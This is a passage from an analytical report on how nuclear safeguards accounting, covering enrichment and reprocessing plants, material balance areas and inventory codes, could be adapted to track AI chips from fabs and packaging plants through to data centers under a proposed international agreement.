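If inspectors check 20 percent of the cylinders, their chance of finding at least one false cylinder is 20 percent when there is one, 36 percent when there are two and 89 percent when there are ten. Two of the natural uranium cylinders in the example together contain more than one significant quantity of uranium-235, so a 20 percent check would probably miss a diversion of that size. The IAEA can raise the share it checks by carrying out more inspections. The operator could also take a little from many cylinders, but this would give inspectors more chances to find a discrepancy if their measurements were accurate enough.

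The selection must also be a surprise. In newer arrangements, the operator enters each cylinder movement into an electronic "mailbox," usually within a day, and cannot change the entry afterwards. The cylinder then stays in an agreed place for an agreed time. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can choose any cylinder listed in the mailbox, so the operator has to commit to a figure before knowing whether anyone will check it.

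According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors typically visit the cascade halls 4 to 14 times a year and request access within two hours of notifying the authorities. They look for undeclared feed or withdrawal equipment and for changes to the pipes connecting the centrifuges. They may also measure the enrichment of gas in the pipes and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium.

Inspectors do not need to see the inside of a centrifuge. The rotors and bearings stay inside their casings, and the operator can plan a fixed inspection route that shows the relevant pipes but not the secret equipment. Inspectors may compare the pipes with reference photographs, which normally stay at the plant in a container sealed jointly by the IAEA and the national authorities. Operators and governments generally do not allow video cameras in the centrifuge halls.

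The compromise leaves gaps between visits. The goal is to detect the production of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within one month, but four visits a year are three months apart on average, so they could not meet the goal on their own. Even with 14 visits a year, some intervals could be longer than a month because the timing is unpredictable.

### Undeclared feed and product

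An enrichment plant can make undeclared enriched uranium and still have a perfect material balance. If the operator secretly brings in extra natural uranium, enriches it, and removes both the product and the tails without recording any of the cylinders, the declared balance stays the same.

Let F, P and W be the declared feed, product and tails, and f, p and w the undeclared amounts. If nothing accumulates in the plant and there are no measurement errors, then

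F − P − W = 0

f − p − w = 0

The inspectors' calculation includes only the first line. The same is true of uranium-235, because the undeclared product and tails together contain the same amount of it as the undeclared feed. In the example year below, the feed contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the product 4 percent and the tails 0.25 percent.

| Uranium | Declared | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 t | 100 t |
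| Product | 122.9 t | 12.3 t |
| Tails | 877.1 t | 87.7 t |
| Feed minus product and tails | 0 t | 0 t |

The undeclared product contains about 490 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than six significant quantities. Inspectors would not find it by using more accurate scales or by checking every declared cylinder.

Inspectors have to look for signs of the hidden flow itself, such as an unexpected feed station, an unlisted cylinder or a new pipe. The search is easier when the process area has fewer openings, and automatic tracking of all cylinders can reveal ones that should not be there.

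Another check compares the declared production with the plant's capacity. The plant in the example did 10 percent more enrichment work than its operator declared. That would have been impossible if the declared work equaled the plant's full capacity, but possible if it equaled 90 percent, since the total would then be 99 percent. The method therefore depends on knowing the true capacity and explaining any period when the plant seems partly idle.

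Since 1996 the IAEA has wiped surfaces to collect environmental samples and checked them for traces of uranium with a higher enrichment than the operator declared. This method works less well against extra production at the normal enrichment, which would leave the same traces as legal production.

Chip factories could have the same problem. If a fab processed unrecorded wafers and shipped the dies without recording them, its declared balance could still show no discrepancy. An accounting zone would need an independent check on production as well as an accurate count of what enters and leaves.

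### A reprocessing plant

Reprocessing plants separate plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. They receive countable fuel assemblies but soon turn them into liquids, and much of the plutonium they recover could be used directly in a weapon. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* divides an example plant into four areas: spent fuel receipt and the head end, where the operator cuts up and dissolves the fuel; the main process; waste handling; and products.

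Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of heavy metal (mainly uranium, with some plutonium) per year, according to *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* by Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007). The plant stores spent fuel assemblies in a pond, cuts them into short pieces and dissolves the fuel in hot nitric acid. A centrifuge removes solid particles from the solution. Chemical extraction then separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste and from each other. The plant mixes the plutonium with some of the uranium and converts the mixture into an oxide powder.

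The table applies the IAEA's four-area example to Rokkasho's equipment. It adds a conversion area, which the IAEA suggests as an option for more complex plants. The table is a reconstruction, and the plant's agreed boundaries may differ.

| Area | Inventory points | Main flow points and measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt and head end | Fuel in the pond; material in the cutting and dissolving equipment | Count of arriving assemblies; volume and samples at the input accountancy vessel |
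| Main process | Solutions in tanks and extraction equipment | Input accountancy vessel; volume and samples at the output accountancy vessel for plutonium |
| Conversion | Solutions, powder and deposits in the equipment | Output accountancy vessel; measurements and samples of finished powder |
| Products | Containers of mixed oxide and uranium oxide | Measured containers arriving from conversion and leaving the plant |
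| Waste | Tanks and containers of waste | Radiation measurements of waste streams and packages |

The input accountancy vessel is a natural boundary because it is the first place where the operator can measure the plutonium well. The contents are liquid, the tank has a known relationship between liquid level and volume, and staff can mix the solution before they take samples. The quantity of plutonium is the volume times the concentration. For example, 20,000 liters at 2 grams per liter contain 40 kilograms. If the standard deviation is 0.3 percent for the volume and 0.4 percent for the concentration, and the errors are independent, the result has a standard deviation of

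√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 percent, or 0.2 kilograms

Before this point, the books use the reactor operator's calculation of how much plutonium the fuel contains. The difference between the calculated and measured amounts appears as a shipper/receiver difference in the head-end area. The main process can then start with a measured quantity, so its balance is not affected by errors in the operator's calculation.

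A well-placed boundary still fails if the measurement misses some of the material. At a smaller plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, undissolved fuel particles reached the input vessel, but the operator filtered them out of the samples before analysis. This was thought to contribute to the shipper/receiver difference in the first material balance area and to material unaccounted for (MUF) in the next (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*).

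Suppose that the fuel contained 100 kilograms of plutonium, of which 1 kilogram was in the particles. The input measurement would show 99 kilograms, leaving a difference of 1 kilogram in the head-end area. If the operator later recovered 99 kilograms as product and correctly measured the other kilogram in the waste, the main process would appear to have produced a kilogram from nothing, and its MUF would be −1 kilogram. This is why a sample has to represent everything that crosses the boundary.

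Waste gets its own area because its contents are difficult to measure. At Rokkasho, instruments detect neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and inspectors estimate the plutonium from its ratio to curium. The method assumes that this ratio stays roughly constant through the plant, which Durst and colleagues question. The process is meant to separate plutonium from other elements, so there is good reason to check the assumption at each stage.

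For Rokkasho, the safeguards goal is to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium within one month. An annual inventory, for which the operator shuts down and cleans out the plant, cannot meet that goal, so the plant uses near-real-time accountancy, with a new balance every seven to ten days. Instruments monitor the solutions in 92 vessels, and neutron detectors estimate how much plutonium remains in the powder-processing equipment. Inspectors and Japanese specialists analyze samples in an on-site laboratory.

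As of 2007, the system collected roughly 2 gigabytes of data a day from more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. The extra measurement points had made the accounts more timely, but some sample results still arrived late, and inspectors had to evaluate much of the data by hand because the automatic analysis was incomplete. The plant also needed inspectors on site at all times.

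Durst and colleagues also describe a design for a US pilot plant that would separate metals at high temperature, using molten salt or metal instead of acid. The design divides the plant and its adjoining fuel production line into six areas: a cell for receiving spent fuel, a process cell, a fuel production hall, a product store, a waste cell, and an area for fabricating and storing fresh fuel. About 30 kilograms of plutonium, almost four significant quantities, would remain in the process equipment, and inspectors could not verify this hold-up directly.

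If the hold-up stayed constant, it would cancel out of the balance. With 30 kilograms at the beginning and 30 at the end, its contribution to material unaccounted for (MUF) would be 30 − 30 = 0. But if someone removed 5 kilograms from the equipment and the operator still recorded 30, the loss would stay hidden until material built up again or the operator cleaned the equipment. A smaller hold-up would reduce the amount of material recorded without being measured.

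### Features that chip zones could copy

The right-hand column of this table contains design suggestions, not existing rules for chips.

| Nuclear layout | Feature | Possible use in an accounting zone |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | Several inventory points inside one area | A data center could count installed accelerators, spares and failed units separately |
| Power reactor | Seals on items that are hard to reach | Inspectors could seal a server rack after counting its accelerators |
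| Fuel fabrication plant | Item stores separate from the process | A packaging plant could keep incoming dies and finished accelerators in separate zones from the packaging line |
| Fuel fabrication plant | Checks on claimed losses | Inspectors could compare reported die failures with test records and scrap |
| Enrichment plant | Fixed declarations, waiting times and random checks | A distributor could declare shipments and hold them briefly in case an inspector wants to see them |
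| Enrichment plant | Unannounced visits along an agreed route | Inspectors could look for undeclared production at a fab without seeing its most sensitive equipment |
| Reprocessing plant | A boundary at the first good measurement | A fab's zone could end just after the test that identifies working dies |
| Reprocessing plant | A separate area for waste | Rejected dies and broken accelerators could stay in a scrap zone until someone verifies their destruction |

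## What to count, and where accounting for chips begins and ends

Every nuclear plant can account for uranium in the same units, because a gram of uranium is the same quantity in a powder, a pellet or a fuel assembly. The IAEA's model agreement prescribes grams for plutonium and enriched uranium, with a second figure for the fissile isotopes in the uranium, and kilograms for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Chipmaking has no such common unit, because the weight of the silicon is a poor measure of computing power and the items to count change from wafers to dies to accelerators.

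### From wafers to racks

| Stage | What staff can count | Relation to the previous unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers | None |
| Testing and cutting | Working dies | One wafer yields many, but nobody knows how many before the test |
| Packaging | Accelerators | Each contains one or more dies and several stacks of memory |
| Board assembly | Boards | Each carries one or more accelerators |
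| Server assembly | Servers | Each holds one or more boards |
| Installation | Racks | Each usually holds several servers |

Cutting a wafer into dies destroys the wafer, and packaging seals the dies inside an accelerator. Both steps need a conversion entry because the old unit disappears from the accounts. Later steps only install the accelerator in larger equipment, where it keeps its own identity. The accounts can therefore keep counting accelerators all the way to the data center and record each one's board, server and rack as its location.

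Counting servers instead of accelerators could miss removed accelerators, because people can open servers. Suppose 125 servers hold eight accelerators each, 1,000 in all. If someone removes one accelerator from each of 50 servers, an inspector will still count 125 servers, but only 950 accelerators remain. Counting servers is enough only if each one has an intact seal from an earlier check.

For packaging, a conversion entry has to satisfy

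dies used = accelerators made × dies per accelerator + dies spoiled

If a plant makes 1,000 accelerators with two dies each and spoils 60 dies, again as an illustration, the entry is:

| Account | Change |
|---|---|
| Working dies | −2,060 |
| Accelerators | +1,000 |
| Spoiled dies | +60 |

In a nuclear category change, such as from natural to enriched uranium (IAEA code NE), both figures are weights, so inspectors can compare them directly. When a conversion entry records 2,060 dies becoming 1,000 accelerators, inspectors can check the figures only if they know the accelerator's design and can examine the spoiled dies.

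Counting memory stacks provides a second check. If a plant declares 1,000 accelerators with six stacks each, it should have used 6,000 stacks. If it used 6,600 and can't show that the extra 600 were spoiled, it may have made 100 undeclared accelerators.

### Units or computing capacity

An alternative is to count computing capacity, usually in multiples of Nvidia's H100 accelerator. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It also expresses this as a total processing performance of 15,824, which is the speed in trillions of operations per second (989) multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits (16).

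Counting units and counting capacity can each hide a substitution. In this illustration, model A is rated at one H100-equivalent and model B at two.

| Contents of the zone | Model A | Model B | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to the books | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| After a thief swaps 40 of model B for 40 of model A | 140 | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| After a thief swaps 40 of model B for 80 of model A | 180 | 60 | 240 | 300 |

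The first theft leaves the number of units unchanged, and the second leaves the capacity unchanged. Recording both totals would reveal either theft, much as separate balances for total uranium and uranium-235 reveal a swapped cylinder. But two totals are not enough if the zone also holds a third model, C, with a rating of three. A thief could then replace two of model B with one A and one C without changing the number of units or the capacity, since 2 + 2 = 1 + 3.

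It is therefore better to keep a separate account for each model and calculate capacity from those accounts. Separate accounts still would not reveal that someone had swapped a working accelerator for a broken one of the same model, so staff also need to check serial numbers and test a sample.

A chip's rating can also depend on the number format used. If a chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 6,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, its total processing performance is 16,000 by the first measure and 24,000 by the second, or 1.0 and 1.5 H100-equivalents. Unless the rules fix one rating per model, a zone's capacity could change even if its chips stayed the same. Capacity is still useful for deciding how serious a loss is and which owners the rules should cover.

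### Where nuclear accounts begin and end

Under the IAEA's model agreement, full nuclear accounting starts after mining, when material pure enough for enrichment or fuel fabrication leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when such material enters the country. For less refined uranium and thorium, the state only has to notify the IAEA of imports and of exports to states without nuclear weapons, unless the material is for non-nuclear purposes. States with an additional protocol also report the location, capacity and output of their mines, but according to the IAEA handbook this does not require detailed accounts. Some states choose to account for ore concentrate as well.

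A state can ask the IAEA to exempt material because of its use, such as gram quantities in the sensors of instruments, or because the quantity is small. The quantity limit applies to the state as a whole, so small exemptions cannot add up to a large one. The limit is one kilogram for plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment, so a state could exempt 125 kilograms at 4 percent (125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1). If someone stores or processes exempted material together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to it again.

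Safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that the material has been used up, is too dilute for any nuclear use relevant to safeguards, or is practicably irrecoverable. They also end when another state takes responsibility for the material. There is no reporting code for returning material to the accounts after safeguards on it have ended, so the IAEA advises states in its handbook to report it as an accidental gain and explain what happened.

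Retained waste stays under safeguards but is not part of the area's inventory. Accountants calculate how much there should be by subtracting the total returned to the inventory from the total moved into retained waste.

### The proposal of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligent AI. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would track AI chips to enforce these limits.

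The draft defines AI chips as specialized circuits designed primarily for AI, and possibly also other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. It acknowledges that there is no sharp line between AI chips and others, so the main duties depend on the size of a cluster. A "covered chip cluster" has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work together. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would qualify.

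In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals would own a covered cluster. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The main duties for chips are:

- Within 120 days, each state finds its covered clusters and brings them into declared facilities. Large data centers can stay where they are, and owners keep their chips.
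- By the same deadline, the state submits a register with the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, and serial numbers where available. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- The state gives at least 14 days' notice of a planned transfer and waits for approval from the coalition's technical body.
- Monitoring of new chips starts at fabrication and continues until their installation in a declared cluster. It also covers the production of high-bandwidth memory. Production stops at plants where tracking is not feasible.

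Together, these rules would supply most of the data for a material balance, but the articles on chip consolidation and production do not divide sites into areas or require anyone to calculate material unaccounted for (MUF).

The draft is stricter than nuclear safeguards about broken items. A failed chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, whereas under nuclear safeguards, retained waste leaves the inventory while still in storage. The stricter rule makes sense for chips, because a repair shop may be able to fix a unit that its owner has written off.

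The draft is looser about small holders. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to each cluster, and the article on consolidation sets no ceiling for a whole country. If 1,000 owners had 15 H100-equivalents each, 15,000 would remain outside the register. The draft forbids owners from combining such stocks into a larger cluster and requires states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues do not expect many chips to remain outside the register once the covered clusters are recorded. A national ceiling like the one for exempted nuclear material would limit the total, but enforcing it would require counting the exempt chips.

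The threshold could also change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Lowering the threshold would bring previously exempt chips into the accounts even though nobody had bought or moved them. The accounts would need an entry for this, as nuclear accounts have for material that loses its exemption.

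### Three possible starting points

Chip accounts could start when a blank wafer enters production, when a die passes its test or when an accelerator leaves the packaging line. For example, a thief could take 20 wafers with 30 working dies each before testing, or 600 working dies between testing and packaging. Either theft could supply 300 accelerators with two dies each.

| Accounts start at | 20 wafers disappear | 600 tested dies disappear |
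|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Gap of 20 wafers | Gap of 600 dies |
| Tested die | No gap | Gap of 600 dies |
| Finished accelerator | No gap | No gap |

Starting the accounts with finished accelerators would be simplest. They are easy to count and can carry serial numbers, and their large memory helps distinguish them from other chips. But a secret packaging plant could then use dies that had never been in the accounts.

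Accounting from wafer start gives the widest coverage but the least informative count. The books would show how many wafers the fab had started, but not how many accelerators they could become. Fabs make phone chips and other products with some of the same processes, and the memory that identifies an AI chip is not added until packaging. To tell the wafers apart, inspectors would need to know which design was on each one, which the fab and its customers may want to keep confidential.

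Beginning the count at the tested die most closely matches the nuclear rule, which starts full accounting once material is ready for its next important use. A tested die is also the first unit whose value the accountants know. But the fab runs the test that determines which dies are counted, so it could report working dies as failures and keep them.

Combining two starting points would cover most of this. The fab would report how many wafers it starts and finishes for each AI chip design, much as states report the output of mines, and full accounts would begin with the tested die. Inspectors could then ask why 1,000 wafers had produced only as many dies as expected from 980. This would still miss wafers that the fab never reported, so it would also need independent checks on production, as enrichment plants do.

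### The opening inventory

The first balance needs a beginning physical inventory, which for chips means finding units that manufacturers sold years ago. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips. They argue that even if new production soon far exceeded the old stock, the danger would depend on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Under a nuclear safeguards agreement, the state sends the IAEA an initial report on all material subject to safeguards. The report covers that material as of the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and is due within 30 days of that date. According to the IAEA handbook, it should include retained waste and material in non-nuclear use, and the state can ask for exemptions afterwards.

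A single reporting date prevents items that move between sites from being counted twice. Double counting could be a frequent problem under the 2025 draft, because states would consolidate chips during the same 120 days in which they compile the register. They could avoid it by choosing one date for all the lists and recording every later move as a shipment and a receipt.

The balance equation cannot detect chips that were left out of the opening inventory. Suppose a company has 1,050 accelerators but declares 1,000 and hides the rest. If no accelerators enter or leave over the next year, the books will still list 1,000, the company will show inspectors 1,000, and material unaccounted for (MUF) will be zero. The 50 hidden units would be recorded, as a gain, only if someone found them.

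Completeness therefore needs a separate test against sales and trade records. In this illustration, the figures cover a country's whole history of AI chip purchases:

| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Deliveries to buyers in the country | 10,000 |
| Recorded exports | 700 |
| Documented destruction | 300 |
| Expected stock | 9,000 |
| Declared stock | 8,400 |
| Difference | 600 |

The 600 are not MUF, because nobody had counted the stock before. They could be in hidden data centers or in clusters below the threshold, or their owners could have scrapped or exported them without a record. Smuggled imports would make the test less reliable, because they could fill the gap in the declared stock without being counted as deliveries.

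Scher and colleagues also suggest finding chips through satellite images, electricity data, interviews with technicians, rewards for owners who come forward and protection for whistleblowers. Larger sites are easier to find. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, while 16 need only about 11 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

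The count could start with the largest sites, for instance allowing 10 days for those above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would match the work to the number of inspectors, but would also give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them. The opening inventory might therefore need to include a stated uncertainty, even though every unit on it can be counted.

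### Entries for increases and decreases

Once the accounts are open, every change needs a recorded reason, for which the IAEA uses two-letter codes. The last column of the table lists chip events that could have similar entries.

| IAEA entry | Code | Possible chip event |
|---|---|---|
| Import | RF | A data center receives servers from a foreign assembler |
| Export | SF | A packaging plant ships accelerators abroad |
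| Domestic receipt | RD | A data center receives servers from a distributor in the same country |
| Receipt at the starting point | RS | A die passes its test and enters the accounts |
| Domestic shipment | SD | A distributor ships servers to a domestic buyer |
| Shipper/receiver difference | DI | A crate that should hold 80 accelerators holds 79 |
| Category change | NE and others | Dies become accelerators (a conversion entry) |
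| Rebatching | RM, RP | A technician moves accelerators to another server in the same zone |
| Transfer to retained waste | TW | Failed dies go into a locked scrap store |
| Measured discard | LD | A contractor shreds accelerators after inspectors have identified them |
| Other loss | LA | A fire destroys a server, or the police confirm a theft |
| Accidental gain | GA | Staff find an unrecorded accelerator between two counts |
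| Exemption for quantity | EQ | A laboratory's few accelerators fall below the threshold |

Staff would use the second-to-last code only between physical inventories. If they find the extra accelerator during a count, it goes into the physical inventory and makes MUF negative. Similarly, a missing accelerator should remain part of MUF until someone establishes what happened to it. If the owner could book it as another loss before then, every balance would close at zero.

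Entries for destruction are the most tempting to falsify. A company could sell 100 accelerators to a smuggler and record them as shredded, and its accounts would still balance. Inspectors would have to read the serial numbers and then watch the chips being destroyed. The 2025 draft requires such oversight and a certificate, and forbids the salvage or resale of parts without permission.

### What sets the size of a zone

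The first nuclear criterion for the size of an area is the accuracy of its balance. This matters much less for finished accelerators, because a correct count has no measurement error. According to the IAEA handbook, the main errors left to control at item facilities are clerical mistakes.

Staff can trace and correct counting mistakes. If a scanner missed one accelerator in 10,000, a first count of 1 million would be about 100 short, but staff could use the missing serial numbers to look for those units. Accuracy would still limit the size of zones that handle untested wafers, and a very large zone might be hard to count before its contents move.

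The boundaries of most chip zones would depend on other considerations. For example, a campus might have four data halls. A cloud company runs two, a tenant runs the third behind its own locks, and the fourth is used for classified government work.

One reason to give the tenant's hall its own zone is that a different company has custody of the chips there. If one zone covered both companies and ten accelerators were missing, each could blame the other. The cloud company's two halls could share a zone, because the same staff control both and would have to explain any discrepancy in the count.

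The party legally responsible for a chip may not be the one that physically controls it. A cloud company may operate servers owned by a foreign investor, in a country other than the one that licensed their export. Nuclear accounting handles a similar problem by labeling material in the records. Some supplier states require buyers to track the material they supplied, and buyers can do this within their existing material balance areas. An accelerator's record could likewise name its owner and any license conditions, while its zone would depend on who physically controls it. No zone should cross a national border, however, because each state is responsible for what is on its own territory. For nuclear material in transit between two states, the IAEA's model agreement requires them to agree on when responsibility passes, which can be no later than arrival.

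If inspectors could enter only the three unclassified halls, they could not complete a physical inventory of the whole campus. Making the classified hall a separate zone would let them close the balances for the other three. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, and a separate zone would show which accounts depend on those weaker checks.

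Larger zones help keep a tenant's information confidential. A report on the tenant's hall alone would reveal how many accelerators the tenant has and when it buys more, while a joint report with the cloud company would hide this. Keeping the zones separate but restricting who can read the reports would protect the same information without making a loss harder to trace.

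## Fabs and packaging plants

A blank wafer becomes a batch of accelerators in six steps: wafer start, processing, wafer test, dicing, assembly with memory, and final test. Staff can count items at every step, but they can count usable dies only from the wafer test onward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests locating AI chips by either inspecting the chips that owners declare or monitoring fabs. The second option would start the accounts at the fab.

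### Six steps and their counting points

The counting points in this table are proposals. Modern plants generally keep the records listed in the last column for their own purposes, such as tracing defects and billing customers.

| Step | What happens | Counting point | Existing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Staff release blank wafers into production | Wafers leaving the blank store | Purchases; an identifier on each wafer |
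| Processing | Machines build the circuits layer by layer | Finished and scrapped wafers leaving the line | Location and history of each wafer; reasons for scrapping |
| Wafer test | Probes test each die | Dies in each grade | A map of each wafer with a grade for every die |
| Dicing | A saw or laser cuts the wafer into dies | Good dies entering the die store; rejects entering the scrap store | Number of dies picked from each wafer |
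| Assembly | Machines join dies and memory stacks | Dies and stacks entering the line | Batches of dies and memory in each package |
| Final test | Staff test the finished package | Accelerators entering the finished store; failures entering the scrap store | Test results and serial numbers |

The boundaries could come after three of these steps: processing, dicing and final test. This would give a process zone, a test zone and a packaging zone. The stores for dies, finished accelerators and scrap would be separate zones, much like the stores at a fuel fabrication plant. Another boundary inside the process line would add little, because the fab would have to record many more transfers without learning how many dies work. A wafer goes through hundreds of operations and returns to the same machines many times.

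Different companies may own these zones. If a fab ships 500 good dies and five of them fail a second test at an outside packaging plant, the number of dies is right but the grade of five is in dispute, so this is not an ordinary shipper/receiver difference.

The zones would also hold a lot of unfinished stock. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip production, puts wafer testing and dicing at one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing at about eight more. If a plant started 20,000 packages a week, for example, it would have about 160,000 in progress on the day of a physical inventory.

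Outsiders can only guess how far along unfinished chips are in production. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached packaging by January 2026, with a range of 55 to 82 percent, while an earlier Epoch AI analysis assumed an even split. Separate counts for the die store and the packaging zone would show the actual split.

Finished accelerators can sit in stock too. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, many of them probably meant for China. The United States now requires H200s going there to pass through a US testing laboratory first. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that this lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff. A laboratory that handles every unit could also read the serial numbers and check them against the manufacturer's accounts.

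### A worked example

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately

N = πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 814 mm²,

N = 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 millimeters of a wafer are unusable, which would lower the result to about 60. If the fab gave accountants the layout, they would not have to rely on the formula, because every wafer with the same design has the same number of sites. They could use the formula to check whether the declared layout is plausible.

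The accounts below use 63 sites. The other numbers are illustrative: 1,000 wafers started, 20 scrapped, 70 percent of dies good, two dies per accelerator and a 2 percent assembly loss.

| Entry | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | 1,000 − 20 | 980 |
| Die sites | 980 × 63 | 61,740 |
| Good dies | 61,740 × 0.70 | 43,218 |
| Rejected dies | 61,740 − 43,218 | 18,522 |
| Packages started | 43,218 ÷ 2 | 21,609 |
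| Failed packages | 21,609 × 0.02 | 432 |
| Accelerators | 21,609 − 432 | 21,177 |

The 2 percent loss is realistic. At an industry event in 2026, TSMC said yields of its largest packages in volume production consistently exceeded 98 percent, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026).

If nothing is missing, every zone balances. The process zone received 1,000 wafers and sent out 980 finished wafers and 20 scrapped ones. The test zone turned the 980 wafers into 61,740 dies, and the packaging zone turned 43,218 of those dies into 21,609 packages, including packages that failed.

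### What one percentage point can hide

Now suppose that the fab reports a yield of 69 percent instead of 70.

| Entry | Actual | Reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies | 43,218 | 42,601 | 617 |
| Rejected dies | 18,522 | 19,139 | −617 |
| Packages started | 21,609 | 21,300 | 309 |
| Accelerators | 21,177 | 20,874 | 303 |

The false report would hide 303 accelerators, or 1.4 percent of output, and the books would still balance because good and rejected dies would add up to 61,740. The reported yield of 69 percent would also seem plausible to an outsider. According to Epoch AI, yields in advanced processes typically range from 50 to 85 percent and fall as dies get larger. A reported yield of 60 percent would be within that range too, and would hide about 3,000 accelerators.

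A fab resembles a bulk plant even though it tracks every wafer. Wafers are items, and the fab should notice a missing one at once. But the quantity that matters is the number of working dies, which varies from wafer to wafer much as uranium content varies from drum to drum.

A rough calculation shows how much a fab could hide within this variation. Suppose the fab processes wafers in lots of 25 and the average yield of a lot has a standard deviation of five percentage points. For the 39 lots in the example, the standard deviation of the overall yield is

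5 / √39 = 0.8 percentage points, or about 490 dies

The 617 hidden dies are then only 1.25 standard deviations. With the test described earlier for reprocessing plants, the fab would have to hide about 1,600 dies, enough for 800 accelerators, before inspectors could reliably detect it. Even this assumes that inspectors know what yield to expect, which they would not with a new design, because yields usually rise for months as engineers fix problems.

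The total grows with production. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC made about 3.4 million wafers with its 3 nm and 5 nm processes in 2025, and that the four largest designers of AI accelerators used roughly 10 percent of them. If all the wafers those designers used had carried the die in the example, one percentage point of yield would have amounted to about 100,000 accelerators a year.

A fab does have one advantage over a bulk plant: testing a die again can settle whether it works.

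### Rejected and partly working dies

That second test is possible only if the fab keeps its rejects. After dicing, machines pick the good dies off an adhesive film and can leave the others in place. A scrap store that kept these films, labeled with the wafer's identifier, would let inspectors compare each position on the film with the test map.

If someone had taken the 617 working dies from the films, inspectors could find the gaps by counting. If the dies were still there, waiting for someone to collect them, they would make up 3.2 percent of the declared rejects. An inspector who tested n rejects at random would find at least one working die with a probability of about

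1 − (1 − 0.032)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, n would have to be about 92. That is a small sample compared with 19,139 rejects, though testing single dies after dicing takes more handling than testing a whole wafer. A thief could also replace the stolen dies with broken ones from elsewhere, so inspectors would need to be able to recognize dies from the declared wafers, perhaps by their cut edges or a mark on each die.

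A fab could set its tester to fail good dies, and the same tester would then fail them again in front of the inspectors. The inspectors could guard against this by testing reference dies that they know to be good, much as they check an enrichment plant's scale with sealed weights. The chip's designer could also serve as a check, since a designer that pays for each wafer wants as many good dies from it as possible. That check would not work if the designer was the one diverting the dies.

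Many dies are neither perfect nor useless. Chipmakers often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell it in a slower product. Suppose that 65 percent of the sites in the example hold fully working dies, 5 percent hold partly working ones and 30 percent hold rejects:

40,131 + 3,087 + 18,522 = 61,740

If the accounts covered only fully working dies, 3,087 partly working dies would drop out of them at the wafer test. These could still go into about 1,500 accelerators, each with 90 percent of the normal capacity if a tenth of each die was switched off. The fab should therefore keep a separate account for each grade, and a die should leave the accounts only when someone destroys it or installs it in a product that the rules exempt. A later change of grade would need its own entry, because a manufacturer can sometimes switch a disabled part back on.

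Packages that fail the final test need the same care. In Epoch AI's model, the plant discards the dies and memory along with a failed package. The 432 failed packages in the example contain 864 dies that passed the wafer test, and some of those dies may still work. The packages should stay in the scrap store until inspectors have seen them destroyed.

### Checking output against memory

The count of memory stacks suggested earlier does not depend on the fab's yield, and a different company usually makes the memory. For a packaging plant,

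accelerators = (beginning stock + receipts − ending stock − spoiled stacks) ÷ stacks per accelerator

In the example, let each accelerator have eight stacks. The plant begins with 20,000 stacks, receives 180,000 and ends with 27,128. The 432 failed packages contain 3,456 stacks. The result is

(20,000 + 180,000 − 27,128 − 3,456) ÷ 8 = 21,177

If the plant reported only 20,874 accelerators and 426 failed packages, it should have 29,600 stacks left, but inspectors would find 27,128. The 309 hidden packages used the missing 2,472 stacks, and this shortfall would appear even though the accounts for dies balanced.

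The plant could try to explain the gap by claiming that it had spoiled the stacks. That would raise its reported memory loss from 2.0 to 3.4 percent, which is still believable because Epoch AI models a loss of 1 to 5 percent for the more mature version of TSMC's packaging process. Inspectors would therefore have to see the spoiled stacks. Plants already have a commercial reason to track memory because it is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components by the end of 2025.

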